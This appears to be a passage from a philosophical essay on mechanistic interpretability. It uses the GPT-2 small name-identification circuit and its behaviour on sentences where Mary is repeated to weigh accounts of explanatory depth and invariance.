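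With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the difference was still 87 percent of the full model's. Wang and colleagues recognized that this test is not enough. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against copying, came closer to the model's score, within 0.1 instead of 0.46. But when they removed the same heads from the smaller circuit and from the model, the two scores soon diverged, because the model had backups and the circuit did not. The larger circuit stayed close to the model after random removals and after the removal of whole kinds of heads, so it was less accurate but had a wider range of invariance. It was still incomplete, since a search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads for which its score differed from the model's by up to 3.09.

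### Sentences on which the algorithm should fail

The algorithm also applies to new sentences. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" just before the part about John giving a drink. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output. A second version adds "Mary sat on a bench" after "Mary was happy", so Mary occurs three times. In both versions, GPT-2 small still scores Mary above John on average.

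| Times Mary occurs | Algorithm's answer | Full model's score difference | Original circuit alone | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 | Same as original |
| 2 | None | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | None | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A difference of 2.12 makes Mary about eight times as probable as John, compared with about 33 times in the original sentence. Wang and colleagues had already tried sentences with both names repeated and found that the model chose the wrong name 23 percent of the time, but they had not tested the circuit on those sentences.

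Surprisingly, the circuit alone does better than the whole model. Nainani and colleagues trace this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace everything outside it with averages. This includes the connections through which the second "Mary" would reach the duplicate-token heads. The only repetition these heads can still detect is John's, so the test itself reveals which name to suppress, and the circuit suppresses John every time. The circuit's high scores let us correctly answer a what-if question about a damaged network, but they do not explain how the intact model completes these sentences.

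Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit for each kind of sentence. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads and 110 connections as the original. The only differences were ten added connections for the second "Mary" and another ten for the third. Each new circuit recovered a little under four fifths of the model's score difference.

The new sentences therefore limit the algorithm's range much more than the ranges of the circuit's parts. The heads still detect repetitions, steer attention and copy names, but the generalization that the model outputs whichever name occurs only once no longer holds. That generalization still explains the model's answer to the original sentence, because it correctly implies that repeating Mary instead of John would make the answer John. But it is right only when exactly one of the names occurs more than once.

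To extend it, we would have to replace "repeated or not" with the number of times each name occurs, since the model's preference for Mary falls steadily as her name occurs once, twice and then three times. The extra words themselves don't cause the fall, because when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned John again instead of Mary, the difference rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.64.

The order of the names should probably become a variable too. When both names occur twice, the model does better if Mary comes first. Nainani and colleagues point to an early head that attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and suggest that it helps determine which repetition is suppressed. They leave the details for later work. It is not obvious how this head would help, because by their description, attention to Mary at this stage should lead later heads to suppress Mary. Whatever the mechanism,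 the algorithm was always likely to be sensitive to position. Wang and colleagues mention only the names in their three steps, but they had found that the inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and where it first occurred, and that the position has the greater effect.

### Which account is deeper

For both tasks, the ranking of the accounts depends first on which contrast we want to explain. The path for last digits matters if we ask why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 and not 94, while the rough estimate matters if we ask why it answers 95 and not 85. An account of the last-digit path alone could therefore be excellent for the first question and useless for the second.

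The choice of tolerance matters as much here as it did for gases. If we allow an error of 15 percent in the score difference, the original name circuit holds for the original sentences, and no circuit holds for the others. At 25 percent, the extended circuits hold for all three kinds of sentence, while the original circuit holds only for the original sentences. The extended account therefore passes the subset test. At 30 percent, the original circuit also holds when Mary occurs twice, but only because of the accident that points it to John.

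The tests also differ in the changes they include. Someone who wants to predict GPT-2's mistakes will care most about new sentences, while someone who plans to edit the model will care about removing heads. Woodward lets a discipline treat some changes as more important than others, but interpretability research serves both purposes, and researchers have not agreed on which takes priority.

Mary occurs only once in the original sentence, so the ten connections for a second "Mary" are not used. Imbert would count them as irrelevant detail if we want to explain only that sentence. For Hitchcock and Woodward, they make the explanation deeper because they help to answer what would have happened if the sentence had mentioned Mary again. It seems reasonable to include them for anyone who asks that question.

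By the same reasoning, a full list of GPT-2's weights, with the rules for combining them, passes the subset test against any circuit, because it implies the result of every change to the text or the activations. This conclusion is harder to accept. Woodward replied to Franklin-Hall that an explanation counts only once somebody has produced it, but that reply is weaker here, since anyone with a computer can run the network and read off the result. He also cannot say that the details left out of the circuit are irrelevant, because the circuit recovers only 87 percent of the score difference. Anyone who still thinks that the 26 heads explain the choice of "Mary" better than the full list must value something besides range, such as leaving out what makes little difference.
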